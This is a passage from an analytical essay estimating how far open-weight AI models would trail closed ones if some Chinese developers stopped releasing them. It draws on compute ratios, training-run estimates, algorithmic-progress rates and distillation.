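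Meta released OPT-175B, the first open model of GPT-3's size, in May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta reported that it performed comparably to GPT-3, but gave the full-size weights only to researchers who applied for them. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that anyone could download, followed in July 2022, 25 months after the paper. About a thousand researchers built it using a French public supercomputer. By then OpenAI had moved on to models trained to follow instructions, so even a perfect copy of GPT-3 would have trailed the best closed models.

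The two-year lag in the GPT-3 case is longer than any figure from the deletion test, even though OpenAI had described GPT-3's design in some detail. But in 2020 few organisations outside the largest companies had ever trained a model of that size, and hardly anyone had a commercial reason to give one away. The people who built the replacements first had to assemble teams, code and computing time. After a stop today, Nvidia, Mistral and Thinking Machines would already have all three. The GPT-3 case is a better guide to what would happen if they stopped too.

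Meta is the second case. Its Llama 3.1-405B was the strongest open model in July 2024, but in April 2026 Meta released its new flagship, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights. The lead in open models had already passed to China sixteen months earlier, in December 2024, with DeepSeek V3. On the composite that Cloutier and colleagues use for that period, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, close to GPT-4o's 95.5, while Llama 3.1-405B scored 86.

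Adding Muse Spark to the open record, as if Meta had published it, runs the deletion test in reverse. On Epoch's May 2026 scores, Muse Spark (155.1) was well above Kimi K2.6 (151.6), and the strict lag on 28 May would have been 112 days instead of 191. On the June scores, the lag would have been only about three weeks shorter, because Muse Spark loses half a point and an older closed model, GPT-5.2 Pro, now counts as having passed it. Meta's decision not to publish Muse Spark therefore put the open frontier about three to eleven weeks further behind that spring.

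This resembles stop A, since several close rivals remained, and is weak evidence about stop B. Meta also lost the open lead while it was still publishing, so nobody can tell how quickly others would have filled a sudden gap. If Meta had built Muse Spark to give away, it might have used different training data or released the model later.

### What the deletion test leaves out

The test assumes that the remaining developers would have built the same models without their Chinese competitors, which is false for Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models in its final training phase. Removing Moonshot's models from the list without adjusting Inkling's score therefore makes L₁ look too short. This hardly matters on the day of a stop, because Kimi K2.5 would still be available.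 It matters more for Inkling's successors, whose developers would be working with older and older Chinese models.

The test also assumes that the remaining developers would go on releasing what they release now. The quality of open models from OpenAI, Google and Meta is largely a choice, since each company already sells much stronger ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller and cheaper version of its flagship of March 2026, scores 149.0 on the ECI, about a point above the converted score for Inkling, the best American open model. If OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-5.4 Mini, an open model of that quality would have been available four months before Inkling existed. If Meta had published the weights of Muse Spark, stop B would not have set open models back in June, because Muse Spark scored higher than GLM-5.2.

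It is unclear whether the remaining American developers would publish more if the Chinese companies stopped. An American company that published the best open model would gain users who now build on Qwen or Kimi, and the US government would probably welcome it. But a stop would also remove the pressure that Chinese releases now put on American companies to offer open models of their own. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b even though it was behind two Chinese models at launch, according to Artificial Analysis scores quoted by Willison (2025). A company that is content to have the best American open model may see little reason to do more once that model is also the best in the world. Thinking Machines concentrates on letting customers adapt its models and is not trying to beat OpenAI or Anthropic on benchmarks, according to Axios.

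The two assumptions bias the result in opposite directions. L₁ could prove too pessimistic within weeks, because a large company can publish a model it already has that quickly. It could also prove too optimistic, because the remaining developers would no longer have new Chinese models to learn from, but that effect would take a generation or two of new models to show.

### A value for L₁

The extra lag under stop B is easier to estimate than the total, because the two lags being subtracted come from the same index and share most of its faults. On the Artificial Analysis index, Inkling was seven months behind at release and GLM-5.2 was 3.4, a difference of about four months. On the ECI, the difference was about five months between the same two releases and about nine in late May, before Nemotron 3 Ultra came out. Kimi K3 raised the difference to six or seven months on both indices. The extra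 lag in 2026 was therefore between four and nine months, and six is a fair central value.

Open models trail by four months on public scores, so adding this extra lag of six months gives an L₁ of ten months. Using the corrected L₀ of six months instead gives twelve, provided that the remaining developers lose as much on private tests as the Chinese ones do. Inkling's results on the rebuilt index suggest that they lose at least that much. Both the L₀ and the extra lag are uncertain, so L₁ could be anywhere from about eight to seventeen months. Under stop A, the extra lag is zero to three months, so the total is six to nine months with the central L₀ of six.

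These values apply to the day the remaining developers take over the open frontier. Their lag has changed by several months within a single summer, because only a few companies release large open models and one launch can shift it.

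## How much compute the remaining developers have

The remaining developers' best open models would start out about ten to twelve months behind the best closed models. Whether these developers could avoid falling further behind depends largely on compute, the number of arithmetic operations they can pay for. The word is also used more specifically for the chips a company owns, the chip time it spends on experiments, or the operations in the final training run of a model it publishes, and a company with a lot of one can have little of another.

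### Chips, experiments and final runs

The usual unit for comparing chips is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about five million of these, a quarter of the world's total. It also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Chip ownership is a poor guide to how much compute a developer has for training. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, and Google DeepMind cannot use many of Google's chips because Google rents them out or needs them for other products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore counts the chips each developer uses. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI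 0.6 million. These figures are rough (the range for DeepMind is 1.0 to 2.5 million), and they include the compute used to answer customers' requests, which was about half of OpenAI's total in 2025.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only 9.6% of it on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to trial runs at various scales, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed comparable figures when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Over twelve months, MiniMax spent $141 million, 22.6% of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs. OpenAI therefore spent 23 to 35 times as much as they did on research compute, but only 15 to 18 times as much on final runs.

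A company that follows others should need fewer experiments, since it can see which ideas worked. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits that expectation, but Z.ai's share does not. Without its video models, MiniMax's share also drops to about 12%, though Denain and Wu consider this a lower bound. They also warn that spending does not translate directly into operations, because chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

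As a rule of thumb, the compute for a model's final training run is six times its active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, so the estimate needs only two published figures. Active parameters are the ones the network uses for any given token. Each takes about two operations when the network processes a token and about four more when the training procedure corrects the parameter.

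Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports 55 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, which gives 6.6×10^24 operations. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) reports 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion training tokens for Inkling, which gives about 1.1×10^25 operations. The other figures in the table are from Epoch AI.

| Model | Release | Developer after stop B | Operations in final run | GPT-5's run as a multiple |
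|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | stopped | 4.8×10^24 | 14 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | remains | 4.9×10^24 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | stopped | 4.2×10^24 | 16 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | stopped | 5.8×10^24 | 11 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | remains | 6.6×10^24 | 10 |
| Inkling | July 2026 | remains | 1.1×10^25 | 6 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | – | 6.6×10^25 | 1 |

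Closed developers have probably trained larger models since GPT-5, so the last column makes the later models look closer to the leading closed models than they are. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. Its equally speculative figure for Grok 4 is 5.0×10^26, almost eight times as high, though Grok 4 scored lower than GPT-5. The rule of thumb leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training procedure rewards success. Raschka reports that Thinking Machines collected more than 30 million practice attempts for Inkling, so Inkling's true total is higher than the estimate.

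The remaining developers' runs are no smaller than most of those by the companies that would stop. Inkling's was nearly twice the size of Kimi K2.5's. The Chinese developers have got more out of similar amounts of compute. Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b came out eleven days apart after almost identical runs, and Qwen3 scored five points higher on the ECI, which corresponds to about four months of progress at the closed frontier. (OpenAI's model has half as many parameters and is cheaper to run, which accounts for some of the difference.)

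A final run of this size is also fairly cheap. Denain and Wu convert operations to dollars by dividing the number of operations by a chip's real speed and multiplying the resulting hours by a rental price. They assume that training uses 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and an hour on one chip costs $1.50 to $3. On those assumptions, Inkling's 1.1×10^25 operations would have cost between $13 million and $62 million. If final runs take a tenth to a quarter of research compute, as they did at the three companies above, the experiments behind such a model cost several times as much as its final run.

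### Who has the compute, and who publishes their best

Google, Meta and OpenAI have frontier-scale compute, so a shortage of chips does not limit the open-weight models they release. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b two days before it released GPT-5, which had used about thirteen times as much compute.

Nvidia does not seem to be keeping a stronger model for itself. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes the model as the company's most capable yet, and Nvidia published most of the recipe and data along with the weights. But the training run was modest for the company that makes the chips. Under Denain and Wu's middle assumptions, it would have cost about $17 million, and probably less in practice, because Nvidia trained in a 4-bit number format that lets its newer chips do more operations per second. Nvidia could presumably afford a run ten times larger, but it is unclear whether it wants to compete that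 directly with its biggest customers.

The independent laboratories, by contrast, have a strong incentive to publish their best models but much less compute to build them with. The best financial accounts of laboratories that size come from the two Chinese companies that went public, MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* gives the underlying figures, which cover both research and service to customers, as $6.8 billion for Anthropic, about $0.18 billion for MiniMax and $0.19 billion for Z.ai.

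Dividing these figures directly gives a ratio of 18, which is too high because MiniMax's figure covers only nine months and Z.ai's only six. Scaling both to a full year gives a ratio of about 11 for the two companies together. Taken separately, the ratio is about 28 for MiniMax and 18 for Z.ai. Anthropic's figure is less reliable because Epoch AI took it from press reports of the company's projections.

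Thinking Machines may be in a similar position. It signed a cloud contract with Google in April 2026 worth "single-digit billions" of dollars, according to Doolpa's *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Signs Multibillion-Dollar Google Cloud Deal* (2026), citing TechCrunch. If the contract is worth $5 billion over three years, Thinking Machines would pay about $1.7 billion a year. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly thirty times as much. The true ratio could be half or several times that, depending on the contract's size and length.

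Figures for the others are older and less complete. Mistral reported training Mistral Large 3, its December 2025 flagship, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Reflection AI, an American start-up that wants to build open frontier models, raised $2 billion in October 2025, which would pay for about two weeks of OpenAI's compute in 2026. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia jointly awarded Ai2 $152 million in 2025. Arcee trained its largest Trinity model on 17 trillion tokens, and worried a good deal about the stability of the run because it was short of time and compute.

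### From a compute ratio to months

A compute ratio can be turned into a lag if both sides' compute grows at the same rate and both use the same algorithms. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Call the closed frontier's effective compute E, and suppose it grows by a factor g each year. The remaining developers have 1/R of the physical compute, so their effective compute is E/R. The closed frontier itself had that amount L years ago, when it stood at E/g^L. Setting the two equal gives g^L = R, and therefore

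L = ln(R) / ln(g)

If physical compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, g is 15. A ratio of 10 then gives a lag of ln(10)/ln(15) = 0.85 years, or about 10 months, and a ratio of 100 gives about 20 months. The second column of results assumes a slower frontier, with threefold yearly gains from both physical compute and algorithms.

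| Compute ratio R | Lag if g = 15 | Lag if g = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 10 months | 13 months |
| 30 | 15 months | 19 months |
| 100 | 20 months | 25 months |

Each doubling of the ratio adds only about three months to the lag at the faster rate. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, would have expected the margin between the top American laboratories and the developers of open models to grow more visibly, because the laboratories have far more resources. He wonders whether the logarithmic relation between compute and performance explains why it hasn't. That relation does explain why a large ratio produces a modest lag, but the lag stays constant only if the ratio stops growing or something else offsets its growth.

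The formula assumes that effective compute alone determines capability, that developers publish their best model as soon as they have it, and that both sides put the same share of their compute into the models being compared. It also leaves out the time new methods take to spread, which makes the real lag longer. Some methods favour developers with more compute. Epoch AI points out that the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, saves proportionally more compute at larger scales. Training on the outputs of stronger models, however, shortens the lag.

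Three cases give a rough idea of how well the formula does.

At the end of 2025, Meta used the equivalent of 1.0 million H100s and OpenAI used 1.74 million. That ratio of 1.75 implies that Meta would lag by two and a half months. Meta's closed flagship model, Muse Spark, was two months behind the frontier on Epoch's May scores and four months behind on its June scores.

Inkling has to be compared with closed training runs in July 2026, and nobody outside the companies knows how large those were. If those training runs had grown fivefold a year since GPT-5, the ratio would be about 27 and the implied lag nearly 15 months. Inkling's lag was 11 to 15 months on the ECI, by the earlier estimate, and about seven months on the Artificial Analysis index.

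Kimi K2.5 lags closed models by much less than the formula predicts. The same assumption about closed runs gives it a ratio of 24 and a lag of 14 months, but it came out less than six months after GPT-5, the first closed model to beat it on Epoch's scores. A six-month lag corresponds to a ratio of about four, so Moonshot seems to have got about six or seven times more out of its compute than the formula allows for.

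All of these figures depend on a speculative estimate for GPT-5, and an error of a factor of two in it would move the Inkling and Kimi figures by three months each. Because both figures use the same estimate, the contrast between the two models would remain. Moonshot used less compute in its final training run than Thinking Machines but built a model that was closer to the frontier of its day. Compared with the leading releasers, the remaining independents probably lack efficiency more than chips. Epoch AI thinks efficiency might narrow a tenfold gap in compute severalfold, but doubts it can close the gap completely. Moonshot's result is at the high end of that range.

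### Whether the ratio is widening

If the ratio grows by a factor of w each year, the lag after t years is (ln(R) + t·ln(w)) / ln(g), so the lag increases by ln(w)/ln(g) each year. For example, if closed developers' compute grows by a factor of 5 a year and the remaining developers' compute grows by a factor of 2.5, the ratio doubles annually. With g at 15, the lag would then grow by three months a year. If the remaining developers' compute didn't grow, the lag would grow by seven months a year, even if they had free access to every new algorithm.

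Epoch AI's April 2026 essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* finds that the gap in training compute between open models and the frontier has grown, though not dramatically, and that the same is true of the gap between Chinese and American models. Total compute budgets matter more, but the data on them are too thin to show a trend, and the essay offers only a weak guess that the ratio of total budgets has been stable. The guess rests partly on the capability lag having been stable, so it is weak evidence for predicting that lag. A stable lag could also mean that open developers became more efficient while the ratio grew. Reasoning models make the record harder to interpret, because the method brought an unusually large gain in efficiency just as everyone was learning it.

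In February 2026, Lambert, who helps build the Olmo models at Ai2, also saw the lag holding steady at about six months, and expected it to stay between six and nine. But Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, as saying that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. He was talking about AI generally, and he runs a company that would like more chips, but he is well placed to know.

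Differences in spending, compute and revenue are reasons to expect a wider gap between American and Chinese developers. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *China’s open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026) cites forecasts that mostly American cloud companies would make $400 billion in capital investments in 2025 and over $520 billion in 2026. China's large internet platforms spent about $57 billion in 2025. One estimate in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* is that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. Chinese companies also have less revenue to spend on compute. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

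But these facts are mostly about the developers who would have stopped. American export controls do not prevent Thinking Machines or Mistral from renting the newest Nvidia chips, though money limits how many they can rent. The chip market as a whole is a better benchmark for whether they are keeping up. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If a developer kept its share of new chips, its computing power would grow at about that rate. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so its lead over such a developer would have widened by a factor of 1.6 a year, which adds about two months to the lag.

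The final runs point the same way, for what two data points are worth. Inkling's run in July 2026 was more than twice the size of gpt-oss-120b's in August 2025, which works out at growth of about 2.4 times a year. If closed runs grew fivefold, as the formula's example assumes, the ratio doubled between those two models. (A longer series would look worse, because Meta's Llama 3.1-405B of July 2024 took a larger run than either.)

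The closed developers show little sign of slowing. Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that a shortage of capital is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, even though the largest laboratories plan to build data centres for tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. Growth may slow somewhat in 2027. OpenAI expects its data centres to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts that year, up from 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12, their power would grow 2.5 times a year, after tripling annually since 2023. Computing power would grow faster than that, because newer chips do more per watt.

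If Inkling's ratio of about 27 were multiplied by 1.6 to 2 each year, the lag would grow from 15 months to between 21 and 24 months after three years. This estimate considers only compute and assumes that g stays at 15. It could be too low if closed developers use their extra chips to run AI systems that speed up their own research, which Epoch AI expects to matter more in the next few years. The lag would then grow even at a fixed ratio. For Google or Meta, the ratio starts below two, and three years of growth at the closed developers' pace would not increase the lag, provided that they chose to publish what they had.

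## What can be learned from papers and from other models

With Kimi K2.5, Moonshot came within six months of the closed frontier using a final training run about a tenth the size of GPT-5's, partly because it did not have to discover everything itself. A developer with little compute can read other developers' papers, hire their staff and train on their models' outputs. The developers that would keep releasing models do this too, and the companies that would stop are among those they learn most from.

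### How a method spreads

A company may publish its methods, or its researchers may take them to a new employer or discuss them with friends. Outsiders can also work out a method themselves once a finished product has shown that it works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because a laboratory will put much more effort into a problem it knows can be solved.

The diffusion delay is the time between a method's use at the closed frontier and its use by developers elsewhere. One of the few cases where it can be measured is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shape of a protein. For seven months after DeepMind unveiled it, outsiders knew the outline of its design, including its use of attention (the mechanism by which a Transformer relates the parts of its input to one another), but not the detailed architecture or the training techniques. A small academic team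 built its own version, RoseTTAFold, from that outline and published it on the day DeepMind's full paper appeared. By Epoch AI's reading of the published charts, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. The team therefore reached most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy within seven months, with roughly half the training compute.

The other case, reasoning models, is closer to the subject. OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative. On the composite measure that Cloutier and colleagues use, open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, so DeepSeek was using the method months before open models matched the result.

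Both delays are counted from the day the public first saw the product. OpenAI had presumably finished o1 earlier, so the delay from first internal use is longer. Epoch AI has also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If that is true, well-staffed laboratories pick up the idea almost at once, and other laboratories spend most of the delay making it work.

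The delay also depends on the method. DeepSeek could add reasoning to a base model it had just trained, but a new network design needs a new training run, for which Epoch AI allows about three months. Four to eight months from public release is a reasonable estimate for methods that can be added to an existing base model, such as reasoning. Changes to the base model itself probably take longer.

A delay adds less to the lag than its own length, because it holds up better algorithms but not new chips. Suppose better algorithms multiply effective compute by a factor of a each year, and they reach the remaining developers d years late. The lag formula from the compute calculation then becomes

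L = (ln(R) + d·ln(a)) / ln(g)

where R is again the compute ratio and g the yearly growth of the closed frontier's effective compute. With a at 3 and g at 15, a delay of six months adds about two and a half months to the lag.

### How much the closed laboratories publish

The closed laboratories used to publish a lot of research. Google had released several hundred AI studies since 2019, but in early 2023 it decided to hold papers back until its products had used the findings, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that top AI companies, racing to sell AI products after the release of ChatGPT, also asked employees to keep results secret and in some cases to stop publishing.

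Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time of several of their largest systems. In one exception to this secrecy, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released figures in November 2026 on the company's progress in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The figures appeared in an essay calling for common limits across the industry, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), which mostly relays an Axios report. Competitors can learn from such figures what is achievable, but a training recipe would be much more useful to them.

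Developers of open models have become the main public source on how to train a large model. Moonshot's report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), for example, describes how the company continued training Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images and taught it to divide work among agents running in parallel. Chinese AI research in general has also become more influential. Stanford HAI counts 41 Chinese papers among the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

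Some of the remaining developers would keep publishing their methods. Nvidia released most of the training recipe and data for Nemotron 3 Ultra, and Ai2 publishes the data and code behind its Olmo models. Thinking Machines discloses less, and Willison found almost nothing of interest in its documentation of Inkling's training data.

### If the papers stop too

Epoch AI cites two of DeepSeek's methods as examples of what a lab with little compute can invent. These methods also show why it matters whether a company withholds its weights, its papers or both.

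Multi-head latent attention (MLA) reduces the memory a language model needs while running. A model normally stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in the text to avoid recomputing them. These take up a lot of memory in long documents. With MLA, the model stores one much shorter set and reconstructs the keys and values from it, so the same chips can handle longer texts or more users.

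Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers to the same problem, and the training procedure compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, and 4 of 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Unlike PPO, an older method, GRPO doesn't train a second network, which can be as large as the model itself, to predict how well the model will do.

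If DeepSeek published weights without papers, others could still learn about MLA, because running the weights requires code that describes the network. They would learn little about GRPO, because a training method can't be read from the finished weights. If it published papers without weights, others could copy both methods, provided the papers were detailed enough, but they would have no new model to retrain or use as a teacher. If it published neither, others would have to rediscover the methods, learn them from staff who changed employers, or infer what they could from the model's behaviour.

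Methods already in print would stay available. Thinking Machines' model Inkling, for example, uses the mixture-of-experts design of DeepSeek-V3, according to weijinresearch in *Thinking Machine Lab’s Inkling Model Targets Trust and Flexibility in Open-Source AI*. This design passes each token through only a few of the network's many specialised parts. Thinking Machines did not copy everything, and Hugging Face explains that Inkling has an unusual way of representing word order and extra layers that combine neighbouring tokens.

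It is hard to estimate how much the remaining developers would lose if the Chinese companies stopped publishing papers. Epoch AI notes that many of the most important advances, including Transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, also from Epoch AI, attributes this to the large amount of compute that researchers have historically needed to develop and validate the largest advances. On this view, the world would lose few of its biggest ideas if the Chinese papers stopped. But those papers also help ideas from elsewhere spread sooner. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained its reasoning model o1, while DeepSeek published a working recipe for its own, R1.

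The closed laboratories read these papers too, so they would also lose something, and the effect on the lag depends on the difference between the two losses. If the closed developers' algorithms kept improving threefold a year while those of the remaining developers improved only 2.5-fold, the lag would grow by a little under one month a year, with g at 15. If the remaining developers managed only a twofold improvement, it would grow by almost two months a year. These rates are invented, but they suggest that an end to these papers would add a few months to the lag over several years, and little at first.

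### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic progress is the factor by which the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls each year. Published estimates run from 3 to 60, and *The Closing Window* (2026) still cites that whole range as current. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things and partly because the data are poor.

The lowest of these figures covers only pre-training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) finds that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At 8.4 months, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to three. The data cover 231 models from 2012 to 2023, so they end before reasoning models appeared. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a similar rate for image recognition, where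 the compute needed halved every nine months. It also finds that the cost of running models has fallen at about the same rate, after excluding the effect of cheaper hardware.

The part of this progress that spreads between developers is the most relevant to those that remain. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to isolate it by separating the effects of compute, release date and developer. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Progress shared by all developers cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last of their three periods. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so the yearly factor is roughly 3.5.

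Much of the efficiency that one developer gains doesn't spread to others. Mertens and colleagues found that the most efficient developer got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did. They think such private advantages matter as much as shared progress in making small models better. But efficiency also varied 41-fold between the better and worse models of the same companies, so even a developer with a good method may not be able to repeat its success.

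Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured progress among the most capable models, using the scoring method behind the ECI. They assume that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k·ln(F) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The paper estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in the same generation share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. It then calculated b for other models and found that b rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, the yearly factor.

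The estimate of six has a range of 1 to 50, mostly because k is so uncertain. Using only Llama 2 gives a factor of 4, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, they got a factor of 9. They left out models they knew were distilled, because the compute for a distilled model's final training run does not include the compute used for its teacher.

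The highest estimates describe catching up. A closed developer may use a lot of compute to reach a capability first, and others then find ways to reach it with less. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, measures how fast the required compute falls. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis index, it tracks the smallest training run that had reached that score by each date. The median across scores is a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average is 57-fold, which MIRI rounds to 60.

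The higher number depends heavily on the score of 45 points, where the requirement appears to fall 30,000-fold a year, based on six models released within seven months. Leaving out that score lowers the weighted average to about 25. A commenter on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, which used a great deal of compute for their ability, had produced the result. Without them the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew that objection. It is harder to remove the effect of newer models often doing better partly because their developers trained them towards the tests, or because they use more compute on each answer.

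MIRI's own estimate, after considering other evidence, is 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The commenter expected slower progress in general, but still predicted about a 13-fold fall over the following year for one score. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an estimate of 10 for all stages of training together, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

### A tenfold deficit with fixed compute

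These rates show how long better algorithms alone would take to make up for a shortage of compute. Suppose a closed developer releases a model today, and a remaining developer has a tenth of the compute that went into it and never gets more. If the compute requirement falls by a factor of a each year, it reaches a tenth of today's level after T years, where a^T = 10. Therefore

T = ln(10) / ln(a)

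| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor | Months to make up a tenfold deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 25 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers | about 3.5 | 22 |
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models, known distilled ones excluded | 6 | 15 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all stages of training | 10 | 12 |
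| MIRI, median | Catching up, distilled models included | 16 | 10 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up, distilled models included | 60 | 7 |

The results assume that the remaining developer gets every new method immediately. Any delay in getting new methods would add its full length to the estimated lag, because a developer with fixed compute has no other source of progress.

These estimates also give the time needed to match one fixed model, but the closed frontier keeps moving. If closed training runs grow fivefold a year, the model released a year from now will have a 50-fold advantage in compute. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, matching that model would take 26 months from its release, instead of the 15 months needed for today's model. Ho and colleagues' figures also imply a growing lag. On their capability scale, the frontier rises about 0.55 units a year, and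 algorithms alone contribute about 0.3. A developer with fixed compute would therefore advance at a little over half the frontier's speed, and its lag would grow by five or six months a year.

Fixed compute is a pessimistic assumption for most of the remaining developers. Comparing the compute used in Inkling's final run with that used in gpt-oss-120b's implies growth of about 2.4 times a year. At that rate, making up a tenfold deficit takes 14 months if the algorithmic factor is 3 and 10 months if it is 6.

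But a developer that stays small may not get the full benefit of measured progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the historical gains came from a few changes that help more at larger scales. The biggest was the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer. Epoch AI reports from the same research that this change reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6 at 10^15 operations and a factor of 26 at 3×10^16. Some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may therefore come from old ideas becoming more useful as training runs grow.

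*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case of this, in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the available compute. Capability then stops rising until the developer gets more chips. The paper also points out that researchers who had to work with fixed compute might develop methods better suited to small runs. The experiments behind the scale effect used at most 10^18 operations, ten million times fewer than Inkling's final run, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect is today.

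The fastest rates also may not apply to the remaining developers, because MIRI's method follows whichever developer is most efficient at each score, and several of the most efficient would be gone after stop B. MIRI checked its result by comparing two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. That is good evidence of how fast Alibaba was improving, but not of how fast Mistral or Thinking Machines would improve. For the remaining developers, a factor of 3 to 10 is more plausible than one of 16 to 60, at least before counting what they gain from other models.

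### Training on the outputs of stronger models

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Originally, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. The word now usually also covers training on the teacher's finished answers. Open weights allow both forms, while an API usually provides little more than the answers. Hugging Face describes a method of using the full probabilities even when teacher and student divide text into different tokens, so almost any open model can serve as the teacher for any other.

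DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models by training them on data that R1 generated. Epoch AI finds that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed by several orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only several-fold on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Smaller models also did worse. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH and 71.5% on GPQA, while the distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 94.3% and 62.1%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 83.9% on MATH and 33.8% on GPQA, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among GPQA's four answer choices.

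The savings from distillation are smaller on broader tests. Ai2's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI treats that sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation saves, because Olmo 3's training also included other improvements. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time in head-to-head comparisons, but the small models do noticeably worse on tests of factual knowledge.

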